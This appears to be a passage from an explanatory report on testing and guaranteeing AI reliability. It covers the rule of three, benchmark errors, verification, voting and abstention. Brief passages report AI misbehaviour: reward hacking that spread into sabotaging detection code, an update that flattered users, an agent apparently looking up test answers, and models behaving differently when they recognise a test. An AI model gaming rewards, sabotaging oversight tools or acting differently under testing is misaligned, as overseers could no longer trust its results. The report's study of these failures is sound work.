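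Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess on questions that they don't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reports 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different levels of reasoning effort, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences. The low rates show that a leading model can avoid most such guesses.

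A model with a lower guess rate can still give more wrong answers if there are more questions it can't answer correctly. A model that can correctly answer 90 percent of questions and guesses on 59 percent of the rest gives about six wrong answers per hundred questions, while one that can correctly answer 40 percent and guesses on 11 percent of the rest gives about seven. The first model's errors are harder to avoid, however, because it seldom answers "I don't know".

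### Changes nobody asked for

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can alter behaviour unrelated to those examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were hostile or harmful, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, fine-tuning on the same code did not make the model hostile. The effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

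Anthropic found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to game programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that it could game. When it began to game them, other bad behaviour increased too. When asked in one test to help with code for detecting such gaming, it sabotaged the work in 12 percent of runs. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations but not in all its work as an agent. Telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable in those tasks largely prevented the other bad behaviour, though it still learned to game them. Both experiments created conditions that developers try to avoid, so they show that training can cause such behaviour, but not how often it does so in released products.

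Ordinary updates can also make behaviour worse, as Waymo's new prediction method did. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. Accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84 to 51 percent, partly because the newer version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. The company had added a reward based on users' ratings, which weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured flattery.

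A newer model can also be better on one kind of work and no better on another. In *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra both succeeded on 44 percent of single attempts, but Sol completed 18 percent of tasks on all eight attempts and Astra 13 percent. On Thinkingbox, Astra completed 47 percent of tasks on all 20 attempts and Sol 22 percent. A shop that replaces its assistant's model has to rerun its old tests, even if the new model scores higher on published benchmarks, because decisions that were right before may now be wrong. That includes tests for behaviour that the update was not supposed to affect.

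## How much testing does a claim of reliability need?

Suppose the shop sends its refund assistant 1,000 test requests and every decision is right. The assistant may never fail, or it may fail on average once in 2,000 requests and have passed by chance. The second explanation is plausible because an assistant with that failure rate would get through 1,000 requests without a mistake 61 percent of the time. A test with no mistakes limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

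### The rule of three

Let p be the failure rate and n the number of tests, drawn independently from the usual mix of requests. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. Statisticians usually set the limit at the value of p for which this chance is 5 percent, because any higher failure rate would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty. That gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

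For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent tests without a failure. The shop's 1,000 clean tests support a claim of at most three failures per 1,000 requests, and a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean tests. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Showing a tenfold lower failure rate takes about ten times as many tests, and the number of training examples in learning theory's guarantee grows with lower error rates in the same way.

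To have a good chance of passing such a test, a system must be much more reliable than the claim requires. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 requests gets through 30,000 tests without a failure only 5 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, it would have to fail no more than about once in 585,000 requests. The shop can allow for some failures by running a longer test, which for the same claim means about 47,000 tests if it allows one failure and about 63,000 if it allows two.

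But the shop has to choose the number of tests in advance. If it repeats the 30,000 tests until a batch has no failures, it has a 64 percent chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, even if the true failure rate is one in 10,000. Fixing the assistant after each failure doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because earlier successes belong to a different version, and the repair may have changed other decisions.

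The tests must also be independent. Ten rewordings of one request give less evidence than ten separate requests, because a system that fails on one wording is more likely to fail on the others. The bound applies only to the whole mix of requests. If day-30 returns of sealed items are 0.5 percent of requests, 30,000 random tests include about 150 of them, so the assistant could still be refusing 2 percent of those customers. The shop can easily lower that figure by writing more day-30 tests, but only because it already suspects that day 30 is a problem.

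### Rates too low to test

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to support the claim that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a similar claim about injuries needs only about 4 million miles.

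Measuring the death rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it. The uncertainty in a count of x random events is roughly √x, so estimating the rate within 20 percent, at 95 percent confidence, requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and safer cars would need even more miles for an equally precise estimate.

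In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure "just silly" and asks why the fleet has only 100 cars. By Jones's calculation, 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size means that the cars are already in general use, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could demonstrate before then. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would be expected to die over those 275 million miles. The company would also have to leave the software unchanged during those miles. Waymo's school-bus violations began with a software update, so safe miles driven before it could not have ruled them out.

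Rabanser and colleagues cite a stricter target from aviation, where the US regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion flight hours without such an error, or about 340 years of continuous flight for 1,000 aircraft.

Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods could not establish rates this low for any software. They considered two ways around this, one of which was to use reliability growth models. These models fit a curve to a program's failures as engineers find and repair faults, then extend the curve into the future. Butler and Finelli found that they still needed far too much testing.

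Redundancy is the other way to avoid so much testing. Suppose separate teams write two programs for the same job, and each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both programs fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if just one failure in 1,000 has a cause that affects both programs, they fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the target rate. It would again take 3 billion hours of testing to show that shared failures are rare enough. Learned systems have the same difficulty. Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained with different seeds, all ran past the coin, so a majority vote among them would have led to the same mistake.

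### What earlier evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the billion-hour requirement also prompted another 1993 paper. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini explains that the 1993 paper was about how much a period of safe operation should add to engineers' existing confidence. In commercial aviation, the answer was almost nothing, because aircraft fly so few hours before certification.

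Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a system meets the billion-hour target, and think there is a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden fault. If the fault would cause a failure every 10,000 hours on average, a faulty system has only a 5 percent chance of running for 30,000 hours without failing. After a clean test of that length, the engineers should lower the probability of the fault from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. But if the fault would cause a failure only once in 10 million hours, which is still 100 times worse than the target, a faulty system would almost certainly pass too, and the probability would stay very close to 10 percent. The test can rule out frequent failures, but engineers need other evidence to be confident about rare ones.

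For ordinary software, confidence before testing can come from a simple design, a careful review of the code or a proof, which the next section discusses. Strigini considers combining this confidence with the miles a car has driven more realistic than counting miles alone, since nobody would put a vehicle on the road without many precautions. He adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. Most learned systems provide less basis for that earlier confidence. Nanda and colleagues could explain why their network adds correctly on pairs it had never seen, but nobody has a comparable explanation for a large language model's refund decisions.

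The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and Strigini also concedes that this is usually wrong. The calculation is still useful because it describes the best case. If a company's evidence would not support its claim even when nothing changes, the claim is too optimistic.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Testing a language model can provide more information than testing a car, because developers can read the probability of an output that the model did not produce. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated the probability that a model would respond to each test query with a certain harmful behaviour. When the behaviour was a specific piece of text, they could calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities, even if it was one in a billion.

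They then used the most failure-prone queries to predict what would happen with far more queries than they had tested. If p is a query's failure probability, its score is −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as that score rises. Extending the line to a share of one in a million gives the highest score to expect among a million queries.

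Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries fails once in 10,000 runs, so that −ln p is 9.2. The straight line implies that each thousandfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same factor, which depends on the line's slope. If that factor is 3.2, the worst of a million queries has a −ln p of about 2.9 and fails on more than 5 percent of runs. A developer who saw no failures in the original test might not have expected any query to fail so often.

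Jones and colleagues forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, and 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That accuracy is enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to confirm a claim of one failure in 10,000, since the true rate could be one in 1,000. The method also assumes that the line stays straight and that users send the same mix of queries as the testers. A rare type of query that fails for an unrelated reason may not affect the line until someone sends it.

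Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, tried using the model's internals in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often transformers of one, two and four layers would rank a particular token first on random inputs from a precisely defined source. The true probabilities, which they measured by running more than 4 billion inputs, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method was limited to the computation needed to run about 65,000 inputs, too few for ordinary sampling to find even one occurrence on average.

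One approach, importance sampling, uses the model's internals to search for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 10,000 times more common than usual, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000. The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal values, and calculates how often those values would lead to the rare token. Both outperformed ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation.

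Activation extrapolation, the weaker method, may still be worth developing, because importance sampling fails if the search never finds the inputs that matter. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, researchers who searched for the trigger without knowing it found other prompts instead. Activation extrapolation doesn't need an example of the failure, but it does need the fitted distribution to be accurate far beyond the observed values. The Alignment Research Center's later *Competing with Sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. The shop can't use either method yet, because both have been shown to work only on small networks and nobody has a precise definition of the messages that customers will send.

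### Tests that mislead

The rule of three also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, 30,000 tests with no observed failures support a claim of at most one failure in 5,000, not one in 10,000. Testers who use another language model to mark the results therefore need to know what fraction of failures it misses.

Wrong answer keys more often cause the opposite error, by marking right answers wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked questions from 15 popular benchmarks on which leading models already scored well. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got "wrong". One question stated that there were 14 bags of cookies and asked how many there were, but the answer key listed 2. Another contradicted itself by putting the same cows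 in both ten and twenty stalls.

The researchers checked 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. Those 27 problems are 9 percent of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives 5 percent. They also removed 86 of 250 questions from the reading test HotpotQA, but found nothing wrong with two of the three logic tests. These counts are minimums, because the method misses a faulty question if every model gives the answer in the key.

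On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. Developers had assumed as much, so they tended to stop using a benchmark once scores reached 90 to 95 percent, and they missed real mistakes. On most of the corrected benchmarks, none of the models, the leading ones in January 2025, answered every question correctly. When told that someone stirred coffee with a pen and "it" got full of ink, most failed to work out that "it" was the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first one more than 85 percent of the time. Developers can't find such a pattern in the errors of a model that scores 95 percent if half of those errors come from faulty questions.

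Tests of agents can contain errors in even more places. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench had faults, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were much more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. Calibration was also better, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so faulty tasks don't explain those weaknesses. But 26 tasks is a very small test. By the rule of three, an agent that completed all of them could still fail on up to 11 percent of similar tasks, and running each task five times would not change that.

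Leaked test questions make a system look more reliable than it is. A model may have seen the questions and answers in training, or an agent may look up the answers during the test, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently did in most of the successful software repairs that Cursor checked. Success on a leaked question is hardly any evidence that the system will succeed on new ones. If a third of the shop's 30,000 test messages had been in the training data, only 20,000 would count, and the claim would weaken from one failure in 10,000 to one in about 6,700.

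A test can also be sound and secret but unlike real use. Rabanser and colleagues point out that most tests of agents run in a fixed environment, whereas companies move their databases, change data formats and revise their documents. They recommend varying these conditions and repeating the tests regularly.

More testing doesn't help if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Thousands more runs of peralice's task with the added benchmark line would have measured Claude Fable 5.2's lower rate of shortcuts very precisely, but a user needs to know the rate without that line. The safest remedy is to check a random sample of real decisions after the assistant has made them. If failures are more common there than in the tests, the tests are misleading, whatever the reason.

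### From test results to a decision

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft for comment, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a way for banks to use test results to decide whether to trust an agent. Hsu is a former acting head of a US banking regulator. In April 2026, US regulators left AI agents out of their guidance on managing model risk, so banks have no common standard.

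Under the proposal, a bank makes a limited claim about one agent in a specific configuration, including its model, tools and access rights. The claim states how independently the agent works, what kind of work it does, which actions it may and may not take, and what safeguards apply. For example, an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime might be allowed to read customer records and recommend a decision, but not to close a case or contact a customer.

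Before testing begins, the bank sets "floors", conditions the agent must meet regardless of its average score. For the alert-reviewing agent, these include never attempting a prohibited action and never inventing a fact in a report. An agent that fails a safety floor doesn't get a profile. The profile also records whether the evidence comes from the bank's documents, the bank's own tests or an independent tester. It expires after a set period (a month in the examples) or when the bank makes a significant change, such as installing a new model.

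Hsu and colleagues don't give numerical thresholds, and they list the number of repeat runs as an open question. This is a large gap, because how much a floor such as "no invented facts" guarantees depends on the number of tests. An agent that invents no facts in 30 test reports could still invent them in almost one report in ten. It would take 3,000 clean reports to limit the rate to one in 1,000. To support a claim of one in 10,000 every month, a bank would need 30,000 new tests a month, which may be more than the number of alerts the agent handles. Banks could run fewer new tests by counting reviewed decisions from ordinary use, provided that the agent hasn't changed in the meantime.

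The reliability a system needs depends on what its errors cost, which is one objection to any fixed threshold. Suppose a shop handles 10,000 refund requests a month and loses $40 on each wrong decision. At one error in 1,000, mistakes cost $400 a month, and at one in 10,000 they cost $40. Supporting the stricter claim takes 27,000 more tests. If someone has to write and check each test at a cost of $1, the shop would need more than six years to recover the expense, even if the extra testing did reduce errors to one in 10,000. It would be sensible for the shop to stop at 3,000 tests. A bank whose agent sends irreversible payments of $1 million would have reason to run more, because a single error could cost far more than the extra tests.

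A system can also be less reliable if a person reviews its output, so Rabanser and colleagues want the reliability threshold to rise with an agent's independence. If a clerk reviews every refund decision and catches nine errors in ten, the assistant can fail once in 1,000 requests and customers still get only one wrong decision in 10,000. The shop then needs 3,000 tests without a failure instead of 30,000.

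This works only if the clerk catches nine in ten errors. People who supervise a system that is nearly always right tend to become slower and less attentive, and begin to approve whatever it proposes. Hsu and colleagues therefore want banks to test the reviewers too. Banks would record how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject a proposal. They would also occasionally insert a wrong proposal to see whether anyone notices, and block it before it takes effect. If reviewers approved everything by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as more independent than its settings suggest. If the shop's clerk caught only half of the errors, the rate of wrong decisions would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000 with the same assistant.

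## Can correct outputs be guaranteed?

Testing can show that failures are probably rare, but even 30,000 tests without a failure don't rule out one on the next request. Other methods can rule out certain errors, or limit how often they happen without testing the whole system. Their guarantees are usually narrower than "the right output every time" and depend on assumptions that may not hold.

### Restricting the output

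Suppose the shop's payment software accepts only two messages from the refund assistant, `{"decision":"refund"}` and `{"decision":"decline"}`. Any other reply, however sensible, makes the software fail. The shop can prevent this with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a required format. A grammar, a set of rules for building valid strings, defines the format.

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the general procedure. Before the model picks a token, a checker marks each token in the vocabulary as viable if some valid output could still follow it, and as invalid otherwise. The software sets the scores of invalid tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero, and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. For the refund form, this works as follows:

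1. At the start, the model may give its highest score to "Sure". No valid form begins that way, so the software blocks the word and the model has to begin with the opening brace.
2. Both forms are identical up to the decision, so the model can only write that shared text.
3. At the decision, suppose the model gives "maybe" a probability of 50 percent, "refund" 30 percent and "decline" 20 percent. The software blocks "maybe", which leaves "refund" with 60 percent and "decline" with 40.
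4. After "refund", the only valid continuation is the closing quotation mark and brace, and then the output ends.

The model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols. The model may write "refund" as "ref" and "und", or use a single token for the closing quotation mark and brace together. A simple checker therefore has to examine every token in a large vocabulary at every step, which is slow. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does most of this checking in advance. It finds invalid tokens up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for programming languages, and up to 30 times faster for JSON, the format of the refund form. Models can then generate text almost as fast as they do without restrictions.

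If the checker is exact, every finished output has a valid form. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee that the model will finish or that the content will be correct. In step 3, a customer who is entitled to a refund still has a 40 percent chance of receiving a validly formed refusal.

Blocking tokens can even make the decision worse. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that the result can differ from what the model would produce if it wrote freely and invalid outputs were discarded. Suppose the form also requires a reason from a fixed list. The model starts with "decline" 60 percent of the time, and would follow it with a listed reason in 10 percent of those cases. It starts with "refund" 40 percent of the time, and would follow it with a listed reason in 90 percent of those cases. If the shop discarded the invalid forms, 86 percent of the rest would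 be refunds (0.36 out of 0.42). With constrained decoding only 40 percent are, because the software allows both decisions regardless of how likely a valid reason is to follow. *GrammarRL* (2026) addresses this by training the model with the restrictions switched on and rewarding complete outputs. The shop could also add "pass to a clerk" to the form, so that the model has another option when neither decision fits.

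### Proving properties of a network

A proof about the network itself can cover infinitely many inputs. The simplest method is to start with a range of inputs and calculate the range of values that each neuron can take. Consider a network with one input, x, and two neurons that replace negative values with zero:

a = max(0, x + 1)
b = max(0, x)
output = a − b

Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and the specification requires that the output never be negative. Then a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These limits are correct, but they don't prove that the output is never negative. An output of −1 would require a to be 0, which happens only at x = −1, and b to be 1, which happens only at x = 1. The method doesn't account for this conflict because it calculates each neuron's range separately.

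Splitting the range at zero solves the problem. For x from −1 to 0, a lies between 0 and 1 and b is 0, so the output lies between 0 and 1. For x from 0 to 1, a lies between 1 and 2 and b lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. The output is never negative in either half, which proves the property for every x in the range. A verifier can also get tighter limits by storing them as formulas of x instead of numbers. In the upper half, a is x + 1 and b is x, so the output is exactly 1.

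Splitting is what makes verification slow. Each neuron can be in its zero part or its sloping part, so a network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Verifiers use formula limits to rule out most of them in large groups, but some problems still take too long.

Developers of these tools compare them every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second and settled 3,108.

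Most of the networks are small. One set of problems uses 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and only five inputs, so a proof can cover a whole range of flight situations. Another set uses two image transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each, which their designers simplified to make verification feasible. The largest network, still far smaller than current language models, has 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it involve changing a single pixel.

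For images, verifiers usually try to prove that small changes don't alter the output, a property called certified robustness. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to make such proofs easier. One of them classified 83.5 percent of small test photographs correctly. For 66.0 percent of the photographs, a verifier proved that the answer stays correct if every colour value changes by at most 2 on a scale of 255. For a limit of 8, a network of the same design classified only 57.2 percent of the photographs correctly, and the verifier certified 35.5 percent. Larger networks can also be harder to verify. A wider version of the network for the limit of 2 was slightly more accurate, at 85.4 percent, but the certified share dropped to 60.3 percent, and the verifier ran out of time on 14 percent of the photographs even with more than 15 minutes for each.

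The competition also includes a set of text problems called safeNLP, in which a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers and a small network classifies the list. One task is to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence and found the smallest range for each of the 30 numbers that included all the rewordings. The verifiers then try to prove that the network gives the right label to every list within those ranges. The proof doesn't cover new rewordings whose numbers fall outside the ranges, or the language model that produces the numbers.

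The same difficulty applies to the refund assistant. A proof needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody has one for "every message about a sealed item returned on day 30". Even a verifier fast enough for a large language model would need that description.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and an early version of another tool gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, which causes subtler problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. In the long term, the organisers want to require each verifier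 to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

### Checking each output

A process can use an unreliable system and never accept a wrong answer if it tests every answer with an exact checker, a program that accepts only correct answers, however the system produced them. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of independent attempts needs 20 attempts on average to find a correct answer. The checker doesn't guarantee that the model will ever find a correct answer to a hard problem.

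Mathematical proofs suit this arrangement well. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its kernel checks that every step follows from fixed logical rules. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company had a Lean version of the proof a day later, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The same month, its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which computing problems are hard. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that this refutation also came with a Lean proof.

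A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described ten results for which the model had also written Lean proofs. Finding the solutions used about $2,000 worth of tokens in total at the prices of OpenAI's Sol model, so the search can be cheap as well. A checker gives more certainty than experts' judgment, which OpenAI relied on in an attempt in February 2026. In its *first proof submissions*, the company could say only that at least five of its model's proofs had "a high chance of being correct".

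Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that, for each of the ten results, a mathematician must confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. Mistakes are easy to make. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one in Lean gives 0, so 5 − 9 is 0. Suppose the shop defines the days since purchase as the return date minus the purchase date, both written as natural numbers. If a clerk mistypes the year so that the return appears to come before the purchase, the result is 0 days. A program that refunds this item can still have a valid proof that it only refunds items returned within 30 days.

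If a task repeats, a model can write an ordinary program for it once, and a verifier can check the program instead of every output. Once the program passes, the guarantee covers every input in the specification, and running the program takes very little compute. The refund rule is simple enough to check by trying every case. With two possible states of the seal and every day count from 0 to 3,650, there are 7,302 cases, which a computer can check in well under a second. More complicated programs need a software verifier, which may fail to reach an answer. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th annual competition between such tools.

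Even with verified code, the assistant still has to interpret the customer's message. No exact checker can confirm that it understood "the box is dented but the seal is on", because the checker would have to understand the message too. Before the shop pays any refund, however, ordinary code can check exactly that the order exists, that the amount doesn't exceed the price, and that the shop hasn't already refunded the item. If the order records are correct, these checks prevent the assistant from refunding the same item twice, whatever it has misunderstood.

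### Voting

Where no checker exists, a system can answer the same question several times and compare the results. One method is to keep asking until one answer leads by k votes. Suppose there are only two possible answers, each vote is right with probability p, and the votes are independent.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now change every right vote in it to a wrong one and every wrong vote to a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by k, and its probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The original sequence is more likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so the right answer's total chance of winning is greater than the wrong answer's by the same factor. Since one of them eventually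 wins, the two chances add up to 1, which gives

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.99, then (1 − p)/p is 1/99, and each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely. For a task of a million steps in which every step must be right, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong result per step | Expected wrong steps in a million | Chance that all steps are right |
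|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 102 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.03 | 36 percent |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99 percent |

Requiring a lead of three votes takes an average of 3.1 votes per step and a lead of four takes 4.1, so about one extra vote per step raises the chance of complete success from 36 to 99 percent. Voting therefore counters the build-up of errors over long tasks, and the total number of votes needed grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

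Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this method on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In each call, the model received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and had to give the next move and the resulting positions.

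Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model whose error rate on single moves was on the order of one in 1,000. Some models made fewer errors, but their higher prices outweighed the savings from needing fewer votes. From a sample of moves, the researchers calculated that a lead of three votes would be enough, and the system then made every move correctly.

A short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a known procedure for a very long time, and they supplied the strategy so that the model didn't have to plan. The experiment shows that voting can make a fairly unreliable model extremely reliable if a task divides into small steps with answers that are easy to compare. By their formula, if the model has a 0.99 probability of getting each move right, requiring 1,000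 moves per call instead of one raises the cost about 23,000 times, because separate calls hardly ever produce the same correct sequence. It is unclear how many real tasks can be divided this way.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which was not fully true in the experiment. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every move, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves. This happened much more often when the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these answers, which were more likely to be wrong, reduced the problem. Constrained decoding would have hidden the formatting errors by forcing every answer into the right format. Even with those answers discarded, one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle, for no obvious reason.

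A single difficult step can make a task fail. Suppose a model is right 99 percent of the time on every step of a million-step task except one, where it gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right answer 40 percent. If voting stops when one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins that step only 23 percent of the time, so the whole task can't succeed more often than that. Raising the required lead to ten lowers the figure to 1.7 percent, because more votes make the model's most common answer more certain to win. A random sample of 10,000 steps would have a 1 percent chance of including the faulty one. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, so that the votes are less likely to share a mistake.

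Voting would help the refund desk with errors that occur at random from run to run. If the assistant handles a message correctly on 90 percent of runs, repeating the run until one answer leads by three votes reduces the error rate on that message from one in ten to one in 730, and takes just under four votes on average. But voting won't help if the assistant has learned to stop refunding after day 29, because every run will wrongly refuse a day-30 return.

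### Declining to answer

A system can also make fewer mistakes through selective prediction, in which it answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the other cases to people. Suppose the assistant would decide 100 of 1,000 requests wrongly, and the shop sends the 200 decisions with the lowest confidence to a clerk. If those include 84 of the errors, the assistant makes 16 errors in the remaining 800 decisions, or 2 percent. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the clerk gets about 20 of the errors and the assistant's error rate stays at about 10 percent. Training that rewards guessing makes this approach harder, because it makes the model less likely to express uncertainty.

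A guarantee can limit either the probability that a system answers a request wrongly or the error rate among the answers it gives. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains that some earlier work limits the first. An assistant that answers only 4 percent of requests and gets half of them wrong meets a 5 percent limit on the first measure, because it answers just 2 percent of all requests wrongly. Customers care more about the error rate among the answers they get, which is 50 percent. That paper and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) both aim to control this second rate.

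Conformal prediction is a general way to turn confidence scores into a guarantee. Instead of one answer, the system returns a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, 1 − α. It needs n calibration cases, which are past cases with known right answers that the developers did not use for training. With 99 calibration cases and α at 0.05, the shop would do the following:

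1. For each calibration case, take the probability that the assistant gave to the right decision and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the right decision seemed unlikely to the assistant.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up if necessary. Here that is the 95th. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new request, return every decision whose score is at most 0.7, which means every decision with a probability of at least 0.3.

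If the assistant gives "refund" a probability of 0.9, the set contains only "refund", and the shop can pay. If it gives "refund" 0.6 and "decline" 0.4, the set contains both, and a clerk decides. Written as a formula, with X for the new request, Y for its right decision and C(X) for the set, the guarantee is

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines to mean that reordering the cases doesn't change their joint probability. When the new case's score is ranked with the scores of the 99 calibration cases, it is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. This gives it a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 95, and ties can only raise that chance. The guarantee holds even if the assistant's probabilities are poor, but more of the sets will then contain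 both decisions and the clerk will have more work.

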